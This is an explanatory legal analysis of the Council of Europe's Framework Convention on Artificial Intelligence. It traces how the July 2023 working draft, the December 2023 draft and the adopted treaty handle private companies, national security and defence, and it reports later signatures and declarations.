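# The July 2023 Consolidated Working Draft of the Council of Europe's AI Convention

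## What the July 2023 draft was and how to read it

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty that commits governments to keep the design and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. On 7 July 2023, while the treaty was still being negotiated, the negotiators published the current text as the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), document CAI(2023)18 (the "July draft"). The draft was less finished than its preamble and 34 articles suggest. Delegations had argued over the opening and closing parts line by line, but the middle, which contains most of the duties, was largely a proposal from their Chair that they had not yet discussed.

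### The Committee and who was in the room

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, based in Strasbourg and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Every EU country belongs to it, and so do others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Its governments act through a Committee of Ministers, which assigned the drafting of the treaty to a specialised Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI, "the Committee"). The Committee's Chair was Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, whom the members re-elected by acclamation in April 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). Schneider and the secretariat wrote the base texts, which the delegations then commented on and rewrote.

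States from outside Europe took part as observers. The explanatory report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the finished treaty, lists eleven: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See (which the report counts as non-European), Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observers only on 4 October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). Australia was still waiting for a decision on its application in December. So at most six of the eleven, including the United States, could have contributed to the July draft. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

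Civil society had a weaker position. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records the Committee's formal decision in September 2022 to set up a Drafting Group restricted to potential Parties, meaning those that might later join the treaty, whether states or the EU. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, then wrote to the Chair asking to join the group, or at least to observe it. In January 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), four member states supported closer observation. Schneider answered that openness did not require every step to be open to everyone, and that observers could comment on the text in the plenary sessions before and after each Drafting Group meeting, and the Committee kept the restriction.

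It is less clear who wanted the rule. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributed it to the United States, which supposedly wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Statewatch relied on a Euractiv story with unnamed sources. That story also alleged that the secretariat had written the American proposal into the September minutes as if the Committee had agreed to it. The official records name no country, so they neither confirm nor refute this account. Even if the Committee had not agreed to the rule in September, it upheld the exclusion in January, knowing about the protest. A month later, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), Schneider gave much the same reason for keeping papers confidential, saying that delegates had to be able to take positions without being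 quoted publicly.

Observers could not attend the meetings where delegations settled the wording, but they could still speak. At the plenary that closed the first reading, Catelijne Muller of the Dutch group ALLAI asked the negotiators for new principles to deal with large language models and other generative AI.

### From the revised zero draft to signature

The negotiators worked in "readings", each a complete pass through the text. The main dates are these:

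- **6 January 2023.** The Chair completed the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A week later the Committee accepted it as a basis for negotiation, without endorsing its substance.
- **1–3 February.** Delegations negotiated the final clauses. They also decided to publish the revised zero draft, although leaks had just led the secretariat to classify the Committee's papers as confidential.
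- **19–21 April.** Delegations negotiated the preamble and the chapter on follow-up and cooperation.
- **31 May–2 June.** The Committee finished the first reading and told the Chair to prepare a consolidated text by 30 June, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023).
- **7 July.** The July draft came out. The Committee's Bureau, its steering group, had decided to release it one week after the members received it, as the Council of Europe's *6th Bureau Meeting, Abridged Report* (2023) notes.
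- **24–26 October and 5–8 December.** The Committee carried out the second reading. The result was the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) of 18 December, the December draft.
- **11–14 March 2024.** The Committee approved the final draft and sent it to the Committee of Ministers, as the Council of Europe's *10th Meeting, List of Decisions* (2024) shows.
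- **17 May and 5 September 2024.** The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius.

The secretariat distinguished the two drafts of 2023 by who prepared them. Its stated aim for the December meeting was to have a draft prepared by the Committee "rather than by the Chair and Secretariat" (Council of Europe, *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report*, 2023).

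### Asterisks and brackets

The July draft uses two kinds of mark, but its cover note explains only the asterisk. An asterisk means that the Chair proposed the wording, with the secretariat's help, and that the Committee had not yet discussed it. Going by the table of contents, 21 of the 34 articles have an asterisk, including all of Articles 1 to 16, which cover the treaty's purpose, the definition of AI, the scope, the general obligations, the principles, the remedies and the rules on risk. The articles without an asterisk mostly deal with how the treaty operates, including the Conference of the Parties (the regular meeting of those who have joined), amendments and entry into force.

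The first reading had just covered Chapters I to VI, but delegations seem to have discussed the subjects of the asterisked provisions and not their exact wording. They had told the Chair to write a new text from the discussions and comments so far, and some of the asterisked provisions follow their requests quite closely. In April, for example, delegations complained that the words "within its jurisdiction and in accordance with its domestic law" kept recurring, and suggested one general paragraph instead. The July draft has such a paragraph at the start of Chapter III. Delegations had also asked for a graduated, risk-based approach, which became the new Article 2. An asterisk therefore marks wording that delegations had not yet discussed, though the idea behind it may well have come from them.

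As is usual in treaty drafting, square brackets enclose words on which the negotiators had not agreed, and several bracketed versions in a row are rival proposals. In the July draft they appear mainly in the preamble and the final clauses, with a few in the chapter on follow-up and cooperation. Articles 1 to 16 contain only one bracketed word, "potentially", in the article on procedural safeguards. Brackets are added only when somebody objects to a provision, and nobody had yet had the chance to object to the Chair's new wording, so their near absence from these articles does not show that the text was agreed. In the December draft, which followed the second reading, the entire articles on privacy, reliability and risk management were in brackets.

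The cover note describes text with neither an asterisk nor brackets as "preliminarily" agreed, and some of it later changed. The requirement of five ratifications, three of them from member states, for the treaty to enter into force remained in the final version. Article 17, which also had neither mark, obliged Parties to implement the treaty without discrimination and listed some twenty grounds, including gender identity. By December the list had been removed, and the treaty as the Council of Europe (2024) adopted it bars discrimination "on any ground", in accordance with the Parties' international human rights obligations.

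### One recital in three versions

The preamble's recital on privacy shows how to read a bracketed passage. In January 2023 the revised zero draft had one version, which was "mindful" of a right to privacy and of personal data protection, and which named the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 (Convention 108) as one source of both. The July draft had three:

- **Option A** kept the January structure but put rival phrases in brackets, so that the text could refer either to a "right to" privacy or merely to "protections for" it.
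- **Option B** spoke of a right to respect for private and family life and a right to the protection of personal data, the latter "for Parties to" the 1981 convention.
- **Option C** named the same two rights, but "as applicable and conferred, for example, by" that convention.

The disagreement was partly about whether data protection is a right in itself or something the law provides, and partly about whom a European data protection treaty could bind. The second point mattered because some of the participating states, including the United States, had never joined the 1981 convention. The draft does not identify which delegation proposed each option.

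The December draft kept all three options in nearly the same words. The adopted text again uses the word "mindful", this time about "the privacy rights of individuals and the protection of personal data", and adds the qualifier "as applicable and conferred", with the 1981 convention as an example. Its opening comes from Option A and "as applicable" from Option C. It refers to privacy in terms of rights but, unlike Options B and C, does not use the word "right" for data protection.

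Other brackets had larger consequences. The table traces three of them through the July draft, the full December text published by the Council of Europe (2023), and the adopted treaty.

| Provision | July 2023 | December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute settlement | Whole article in brackets: negotiation or other peaceful means, including binding arbitration or the International Court of Justice if the Parties concerned agree. EU members may not use it among themselves | Still in brackets. Arbitration and the Court gone, EU paragraph kept | Negotiation or other peaceful means, including through the Conference of the Parties. No EU paragraph |
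| Reservations (statements by which a state excludes or limits a provision for itself) | "No reservation" rule in brackets, with a footnote leaving the question open | Same brackets and footnote, plus an empty article headed "Federal clause (to be drafted)" | One reservation allowed, for federal states. No others |
| Recital on repressive uses | Three alternatives, the strongest aimed at "documented and ongoing" use by "some States", often with private sector tools | Unchanged | Concern about misuse, and opposition to repressive uses that violate international human rights law. No reference to "some States" |

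The revised zero draft included the dispute clause without brackets. In February, delegations questioned whether the treaty needed it. By April it had evidently been dropped, because the EU delegation asked to put it back. The July draft includes the clause, but in brackets.

The federal clause exists because the central government of a federation may lack the power to legislate on matters that belong to its states or provinces. Under the adopted text, a federal state may limit its obligations to what its constitutional division of powers permits. The treaty must still apply to the central government, which must also encourage the regional authorities to act. The drafts do not show who asked for the clause. The United States, Canada and Mexico are federations, but so are Germany and Switzerland.

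The recital on repression made an accusation against "some States". The negotiators kept this accusation out of the treaty but included it in the non-binding explanatory report, among the dangers that the drafters wished to acknowledge.

### What the Chair reorganised

Between January and July the draft shrank from 38 articles to 34 but still had eight chapters. The biggest change was the removal of two chapters that had been in the revised zero draft, one on AI used by public authorities (Articles 5 to 7) and one on AI used in providing goods, facilities and services (Articles 8 to 11). The second included a long list of essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance. The July draft replaced all seven articles with two general obligations, one on human rights and one on democratic processes and the rule of law. This left the question of private companies to the scope article,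 which in July had a single wording and no lettered options.

The duty to preserve public health and the environment was among the provisions dropped. Delegations asked for it again in October, and the December draft had an article on it, with "and the environment" in brackets. The adopted text has only a recital encouraging attention to wider risks, including those to health and the environment.

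The July draft defined only "artificial intelligence system". The revised zero draft had also defined "lifecycle", "artificial intelligence provider", "artificial intelligence user" and "artificial intelligence subject" (a person or organisation whose rights the use of a system affects), but delegations questioned the need for these four in April and the Chair removed them. Without "lifecycle", the July draft had to repeat "design, development, use and decommissioning" in article after article, and in October delegations asked for something shorter. The December draft and the adopted text refer to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The treaty doesn't define this phrase, but the explanatory report gives eight examples, from planning and design to retirement.

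### Three definitions of an AI system

The one surviving definition, that of an AI system, changed twice. The revised zero draft defined an AI system as an algorithmic system that used computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematics, carried out functions that people commonly associate with human intelligence or that would otherwise require it, and assisted or replaced the judgment of human decision-makers. The definition also referred to each Party's domestic law, which could have let the treaty's coverage vary between countries.

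The July draft kept the first condition, dropped both the comparison with human intelligence and the reference to domestic law, and widened the third condition to include any system that generated "text, sound, image or other content" or that assisted or replaced human decision-making. This plainly covered a chatbot that wrote poems. Such a chatbot had been a doubtful case under the January wording, which listed text generation among the functions but also required the system to bear on somebody's decision. At the June 2023 plenary, delegations had asked for the text to take account of large language models.

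The drawback of the July definition was its breadth. Read literally, it includes a spreadsheet that computes averages to help a manager set a budget, because the spreadsheet is an algorithmic system that uses mathematical methods and assists a human decision. As a safeguard, the Chair proposed giving the Conference of the Parties the power to interpret the definition as technology developed.

In October, delegations proposed adding features such as "autonomy". The December draft replaced the Chair's definition with one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had just revised. The explanatory report dates that revision to 8 November 2023, but the minutes of the December plenary put it in early December. The adopted treaty uses the same definition. Under it, an AI system is machine-based, has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers" from its input how to produce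 outputs, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that may affect physical or virtual environments. A second sentence adds that systems differ in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

The explanatory report contrasts AI systems with simpler traditional software that runs on rules written solely by people. On that reading, the word "infers" excludes the spreadsheet. The drafters said they borrowed the definition because shared terminology makes it easier for countries to apply several AI instruments at once. The specific power to interpret the definition disappeared, but the Conference of the Parties may still consider questions of interpretation generally.

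### What a superseded draft is good for in law

The July draft never bound anyone, but it can still matter to a court or government interpreting the adopted treaty. The rules for interpretation are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The International Court of Justice treats them as customary law, so they also apply to states that never ratified that convention, such as the United States. Under Article 31, an interpreter first reads the treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of its object and purpose. Article 32 then allows the interpreter to use supplementary means, including the treaty's preparatory work, to confirm that meaning, or to determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

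Drafts are preparatory work, but how much a passage in this one can prove depends on how it is marked. An asterisked article is evidence of what the Chair thought might win agreement, but it is weak evidence of what the states intended unless one compares it with what they did with it afterwards. A bracketed passage is better evidence in one respect, because it shows which alternatives the negotiators were choosing between. Their reasons are mostly missing, since the published minutes list the issues raised but seldom who argued what. The explanatory report also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

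Deletions need particular care, because removing a term from the draft does not necessarily rule out what it described. The July draft mentioned binding arbitration and the adopted treaty does not, but two states that want to arbitrate can do so under either text. The July clause required the consent of the Parties concerned, and the adopted Article 29 allows negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice", which includes arbitration. Since that ordinary meaning is clear, the deleted words cannot be used to change it under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

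## Whether the treaty covers private companies

The caution about deletions matters most for the article on scope. In January 2023 that article applied "regardless of whether" those building or using an AI system were public or private. By July those words had been removed, and nothing about companies had replaced them. Only states and the EU can join the treaty, so it cannot bind a company directly. The question was how far governments would have to make companies follow its rules.

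### From an express rule to silence

Article 4(2) of the Council of Europe's revised zero draft applied the treaty to both public and private actors throughout an AI system's lifecycle, but later articles set different rules for them. Article 5 required full compatibility with human rights when AI informed the decisions of a public authority or a company acting on its behalf. Article 8 covered goods, facilities and services in essential areas, but it included private actors only insofar as domestic or international law already required them to respect human rights. Article 25 applied more broadly, requiring governments to ensure that the "providers" and "users" of AI, which by definition included companies, took preventive measures against risks and kept records.

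The July draft's scope depended on what an AI system might do, not on who ran it. Article 4(1) applied the treaty to the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 5 required governments to ensure that "all activities" involving AI systems were compatible with their human rights obligations. The phrase "private sector" remained only in the bracketed recital on repressive governments.

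In its ordinary meaning, the July wording covered companies. A bank's credit-scoring system can interfere with people's rights as easily as a ministry's can, and Article 4 had no exception for companies. It did have one for research, so the Chair would presumably have written one for companies too if the intention had been to exclude them.

The July draft was less clear about how much it would have required of companies. Article 5 referred to obligations that a Party had already undertaken under international law or that its domestic law prescribed, and countries differ in how far those obligations apply to private conduct. In the United States, for example, most constitutional rights restrict only the government, although statutes forbid private employers to discriminate. Parties would also have had to observe the principles in Chapter III "in a manner appropriate to" their legal systems.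 Two Parties could have agreed that the treaty covered companies and still have imposed quite different duties on them.

The wording of the scope article is also poor evidence of what the states wanted, because the article was marked with an asterisk. The next round of negotiations showed that the states had not agreed on how to treat companies.

### The three options of December 2023

Delegations took up the scope article at the plenary of 24–26 October. The Council of Europe's report of that meeting lists "the issue of public/private" among the points they raised, next to national security. The Drafting Group then told the Chair and the secretariat to prepare new proposals on the first four chapters for an online meeting on 14 November. When the Council of Europe published the December draft, it contained three lettered options on private actors, the first in any published draft:

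- **Option A** kept July's general scope, which covered companies without naming them.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For private entities, each Party would undertake "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- **Option C** also kept the general scope, but added two separate duties to the chapter on implementation. Parties would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to make public authorities comply. On private entities, they would take steps "to address progressively risks and impacts".

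None of these options exempted companies. They differed in how much a government had to achieve and how soon. Under Option A, a government that left a harmful commercial system unregulated could have been in breach from the day the treaty bound it. Under Option B, it would have been in breach only if it had failed to take appropriate steps, and it would have had considerable discretion over which steps were appropriate. Under Option C, it could have cited its progress so far in its defense.

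The wording of Options B and C resembles that of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose parties agree to take steps towards realising its rights progressively. That wording makes sense in the Covenant because a poor state may be unable to fund housing and health care. It is harder to justify for rules on how companies use AI, where the obstacle is more likely to be a country's legal tradition or its government's views on regulation.

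### The compromise in Article 3

The adopted Article 3 combines elements of each option. It opens with the general scope of Options A and C. Subparagraph (a) follows Option B and requires Parties to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. Subparagraph (b) covers all other private actors. It follows Option C but omits the word "progressively", so Parties must "address risks and impacts" arising from what these actors do. They must do so in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, which is to make activities involving AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

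Some private companies fall under (a) rather than (b). According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a "public authority" can be a private person exercising official powers, and (a) also covers companies that work under a government contract or provide public services. The full treaty therefore applies to a company that assesses benefit claims for a ministry, whatever its government has decided about the private sector.

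A Party can meet its duty regarding the private actors under (b) in two ways. It can apply to them Chapters II to VI, which cover general obligations, principles, remedies, risk and implementation, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe when it signs or ratifies, and the Secretary General passes the declaration on to the other Parties. The Party may amend its declaration at any time, and the wording does not bar it from moving from full application to other measures.

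The declaration lets a Party choose its method but not opt out. The explanatory report states that acknowledging the risks is not enough and that a Party must adopt or maintain measures against them. These measures need not include new legislation and can be administrative or even voluntary. Elsewhere the report mentions guidance, court decisions, co-regulation and industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation as ways to carry out the treaty. A government could plausibly argue that its existing discrimination law and an industry code were sufficient.

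The one firm limit on this flexibility is that a Party may not use it to cut back its international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those obligations would have bound it anyway, so the limit adds little. The drafters also expected the approaches of Parties that choose other measures to develop over time, so Option C's idea of gradual progress survives in the non-binding commentary.

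The adopted text also has a reporting duty that was in none of the three 2023 drafts. Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under (a) and (b). A government that declared "other appropriate measures" will therefore have to describe them. The Conference decides the format of the reports. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so a government that submits a report with little detail can expect questions from other governments but no penalty.

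### One recruitment system under each text

Suppose a private supermarket chain uses software to rank job applications and rejects the lower half unread. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with career gaps, so it rejects more women than men. The explanatory report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. The table shows what the country's government would have to do about the software.

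| Text | The government's duty |
|---|---|
| Revised zero draft | Ensure that the chain complies with the human rights rules that already bind private employers, takes preventive measures and keeps records |
| July draft | Ensure that the chain's use of the software is compatible with the state's non-discrimination obligations, and observe the same principles as for a ministry's software |
| December draft, Option A | As in July |
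| December draft, Option B | Take "appropriate steps", since the chain is outside the main scope |
| December draft, Option C | Address the risk progressively, although the chain is within the scope |
| Adopted text, with a declaration applying Chapters II to VI | Have measures on equality, transparency, accountability, remedies and risk management that reach the chain |
| Adopted text, with a declaration of other appropriate measures | Address the risk of discrimination by means of its own choice, such as existing equality law and guidance for employers |

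The revised zero draft was less clear here than its words "regardless of whether" suggest. Article 4(1) limited the treaty to particular contexts, and the relevant one was the provision of goods, facilities and services. Employment was on the list of essential areas, so the chain was probably covered, but an employer choosing its own staff is not obviously providing a service to anyone. The July draft had no such condition, so it covered the chain more clearly, even though, unlike the revised zero draft, it never mentioned companies.

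Under the adopted text, the type of declaration could matter a great deal to a rejected applicant. If her government has applied Chapters II to VI to private actors, it must provide for remedies, including enough information for people to contest decisions that significantly affect their human rights. If it has chosen other measures, she may well have a claim under equality law but never find out that software rejected her. The treaty itself does not let her sue the chain in either case, because that depends on the national rules that carry it out.

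The declaration would make no difference if a public hospital used the same software to select nurses, because the hospital is a public authority and subparagraph (a) would apply. Subparagraph (a) would also apply to a private recruitment agency that ran the software on the hospital's behalf.

### The argument over flexibility

Before the treaty was adopted, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, gave an opinion regretting that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. Civil society groups had also campaigned for equal coverage. The practical argument for it is strong because companies develop most AI systems and often sell the same product to public and private customers. Under Article 3, the protection of a person harmed by such a product depends on whether a public or private customer was using it and on what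 the government has declared.

The argument for flexibility is that countries differ. The explanatory report refers to the diversity of legal systems among the Parties and to the very wide variety of settings in which public bodies and companies use AI. Article 3 lets a country join without first rewriting its law, even if it regulates industry by industry or its human rights law mainly restrains the government. A looser duty may also protect more people than a strict one if many more countries accept it.

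This argument works only if the countries that wanted flexibility would have stayed out of a stricter treaty, and if they then do something useful about companies. The official minutes don't show whether the first condition is met, because they do not attribute a position on private companies to any state. The declarations are better evidence of what governments are prepared to do, but there are still few of them.

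### The declarations so far

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database showed declarations on private actors from Norway, Ukraine and the EU:

- **Norway** declared when it signed, in September 2024, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. It named no particular law.
- **Ukraine** chose other appropriate measures when it signed in May 2025, and did not specify them.
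- **The EU** declared when it ratified, in May 2026, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and other EU law may contribute.

The EU's declaration commits the EU to less change than it might seem to, because the AI Act already existed. The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe, approved the treaty in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The decision provides that the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The treaty allows Parties to rely on laws they already have.

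The declaration also mentions placing on the market, making available and using, but not design or development, whereas the treaty covers the whole lifecycle. The declaration might therefore not cover a company that developed recruitment software in the EU solely for customers elsewhere. It would cover the supermarket chain if the chain operated in an EU country. The AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and sets specific requirements for it. If the chain operated in Ukraine, its obligations would depend on measures the government has yet to specify.

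### Who has joined

The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The member states' ministers approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May. According to the decision of 21 April, the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU law that only the EU has the power to conclude it, so the EU should become a Party without its 27 member states joining separately.

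The arrangement leaves open how many votes the EU will have in the Conference of the Parties. The Council of the European Union wants 27, one for each member state. If the EU can't get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join as well. A bracketed clause in the December draft would have given the EU as many votes as it had member states among the Parties, which under the present arrangement would have been none.

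Twenty states and the EU had signed the treaty by late November 2026, but only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, after the EU. It had made no declaration on private actors when it signed in December 2025, so it had to make one when it ratified. The Council of Europe's list for November contains no further signatures or ratifications.

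Five of the signatories are from outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of them has ratified the treaty, and none had declared by 23 October what it would do about private companies. The same was true of the United Kingdom. The flexible wording may have helped to attract some of these signatures, but none of these governments has yet committed to a particular way of dealing with companies.

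The EU counts towards the treaty's five required ratifications, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, so at least two of the three still missing must come from members. With EU countries ruled out, 18 members could still provide them. Fourteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The treaty cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if three more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force only on 1 April 2027, and the first reports on private companies would not be due until spring 2029.

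## National security, defence and research

In the article on scope, the drafters also had to decide how far the treaty would apply to intelligence work, the armed forces and research laboratories. A treaty can exclude such subjects, let each Party choose whether to apply it to them, or cover them but permit limits on particular duties, which a government must then be able to justify. Human rights treaties usually rely on limits. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a state may restrict the right to private life for national security, but only by law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The July draft also relied on limits, and it was the only one of the four texts without an exclusion for national defence.

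### From an exclusion to a list of limits

Article 4(3) of the Council of Europe's revised zero draft excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". It did not exclude national security, so an intelligence service had to follow the same rules as other public authorities. Article 5 allowed its use of AI to interfere with human rights only in accordance with the law and where necessary in a democratic society. Article 21 set a similar test for restricting the rights to redress, to human review of a decision, and to know that one is dealing with a machine.

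In the Council of Europe's July draft, the Chair dealt with defence and security in the opening paragraph of Chapter III, an asterisked provision. The scope article mentioned neither. The Chapter III paragraph allowed limits on that chapter's principles only if they were "already permitted" under a Party's domestic law and international obligations, and only for listed purposes. The list began with national security and defence, and also included public safety, the state's important economic and financial interests, and the prevention of crime.

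This paragraph relied on the tests in each Party's existing law and, unlike the January draft, did not require a limit to be necessary or proportionate. For Council of Europe members, that law includes the European Convention on Human Rights, but other countries' tests might be looser. The wording also left unclear whether both domestic and international law had to permit a limit or one was enough.

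The paragraph applied only to "these principles", meaning Articles 7 to 12, and not to the chapters on general obligations, remedies and risk. This made little difference to the general duty to respect human rights, because that duty referred to obligations that already have their own security limits. It mattered more for remedies and risk. Article 14 gave "any person" the right to know that they were interacting with an AI system unless this was obvious, with no exception for undercover work. A government whose intelligence service used a chatbot posing as an extremist to identify recruits would have had to rely on the article's opening words, which let each Party act "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Article 15 likewise required Parties to manage and document the risks of AI systems, with no exception for an army's targeting software.

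The January draft had the opposite arrangement, with a limitation clause for remedies but none for the principles. The gap in the July draft looks more like unfinished drafting than a policy, because it is hard to believe that the Chair meant to let governments limit general transparency rules for security reasons while giving the target of an undercover operation a right to be told about it.

The July draft listed defence among the permitted reasons for limiting its principles, which would have been unnecessary if the treaty didn't cover defence. A government could still have argued that defence was outside the draft, because Article 1(d) of the organisation's founding Statute (Council of Europe, 1949) excludes matters relating to national defence from its scope. Forde (2021) recounts on the blog Strasbourg Observers that the clause was tested in 1950, when Winston Churchill used the organisation's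 assembly to call for a European army and the Committee of Ministers answered that decisions on defence were not the Council of Europe's business.

### December's four wordings on security

After delegations raised national security at the October plenary, the Council of Europe's December draft offered four wordings on it. Each could be combined with any of the options on private actors. The table compares the four wordings with Article 3(2) of the adopted treaty.

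| Text | What a Party may do | Interests covered | Link to other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the treaty | "Essential" security interests, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | Only "if" the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | The same, with "shall not be required" in brackets | "Essential" interests, with the reference to intelligence in brackets | Only "if" the activities comply with international law. Democratic institutions not mentioned |
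| Option B | Take the measures that "it determines are necessary" | All national security interests | Measures consistent with its international obligations |
| Option C | Restrict the application of the treaty's provisions | "Essential" interests, where the AI activities are necessary to protect them | Only "if" the activities comply with international law |
| Adopted Article 3(2) | Not apply the treaty | All national security interests | "With the understanding that" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |

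Option B gave governments the most freedom, because each would have judged for itself what its security required. Option C was closest to the July approach and would have closed the July draft's gap by permitting restrictions on any chapter. However, it was weaker than the usual human rights test because, read strictly, it required a government to show that its use of AI was necessary, but not that restricting the treaty's protections was necessary.

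The December draft had only one proposal on defence. It excluded AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", much as the revised zero draft had done.

The December draft also removed the July draft's list of permitted limits on the principles in Chapter III. This made the text slightly stricter for ordinary government work, because Parties lost their express permission to limit the principles for public safety, economic interests or the fight against crime. The rest of the paragraph still let each Party implement the principles in a manner appropriate to its legal system. According to the Council of Europe's minutes of the December plenary, delegations asked whether even this gave states too much leeway. The adopted text kept this provision as Article 6.

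### What changed in the adopted text

Article 3(2) follows Option A but omits the word "essential". Under Option A, a government might have had to explain why an interest was essential, which is easier for preventing an armed attack than for, say, learning another country's position in trade talks. The adopted text requires only a national security interest, a term the treaty does not define. The required connection to that interest is also looser. Option A covered the use of AI "to protect" security, whereas Article 3(2) covers activities "related to" its protection, which could include screening an agency's job applicants.

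The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" is harder to assess. With "if", compliance with human rights law was a condition of the exemption. A service that carried out unlawful surveillance would have lost the exemption, and its government would have had to meet the treaty's duties on risk, remedies and oversight as well. The adopted phrase can be read as an assumption that states will obey the law, in which case the exemption still applies after a violation. The French text, "étant entendu que", is no firmer. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe says that security activities must still comply with international law. Where they interfere with human rights, they must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right and, where the applicable treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. But those duties come from other treaties, and the report doesn't state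 that a government loses the exemption by breaching them. Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the states' negotiating positions remain confidential, so the negotiating record does not help to settle the question.

For defence, the negotiators replaced December's wording with the Statute's. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty's scope. Unlike Article 3(2), it gives the Parties no choice and does not mention human rights law. It also no longer refers to a system's use, so it could cover defence matters in which no system is yet in use, such as the design of a weapon.

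The wording borrowed from the Council of Europe's Statute has a history that may narrow it. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, associate the Statute's clause with military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations, and point out that it has never exempted armed forces from human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the Convention did not otherwise apply. According to the explanatory report, international law also continues to cover military AI. Soldiers and civilians therefore keep their existing rights, but military AI remains outside the AI convention.

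### One face-recognition system, two agencies

The explanatory report sets two limits on the security exemption. If a system serves both security and other purposes ("dual use"), the treaty still covers the other uses. It also covers ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

Suppose an interior ministry buys one face-recognition system for the cameras in its railway stations. The police use it to find people wanted for robbery, and the intelligence service uses it to follow suspected foreign agents. Under the adopted text, the treaty applies to the police searches, so the ministry must deal with risks such as false matches. The ministry may leave out the intelligence service's searches. Since both agencies use the same software, the service would still benefit from any accuracy tests the ministry ran for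 the police. The treaty would not cover what only the service does, such as choosing whom to put on its watchlist and keeping records of its searches.

The treaty's provisions on remedies apply if the system mistakes a passenger for a robber, but they need not apply if it mistakes her for a foreign agent. In the second case, she may never learn why officers stopped her. In a Council of Europe country, she could still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, including its right to an effective remedy.

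The July draft would have covered both agencies. Each could have limited the transparency and privacy principles as far as existing law allowed, since the list of purposes included crime and national security. But the ministry would have had to manage the risks of both agencies' searches and provide remedies for both.

The present boundary of the national security exemption is uncertain. If one of the stations were bombed, finding the bomber would be a criminal investigation, but the government could easily argue that national security was at stake and that the treaty need not apply, even though the police were running the searches. The explanatory report confirms that the exemption does not depend on which body carries out the activity. The treaty does not require the government to have this judgment approved, although a national court might review it. If the army installed the same system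 at a barracks gate, Article 3(4) would probably exclude that use altogether. The report's comments on defence contain no similar rule about dual-use systems.

### The objection to blanket exemptions

On 4 July 2023, before the draft was published, eleven civil society organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, signed the statement in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). They asked the negotiators not to exempt AI systems for national defence or national security, and complained that the Committee was considering limitations contrary to its mandate. According to a footnote, the draft was expected by 7 July, so the statement should not be taken as a reaction to the published text. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) confirms that the statement came first. The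 published draft contained no blanket exemption for national defence or national security.

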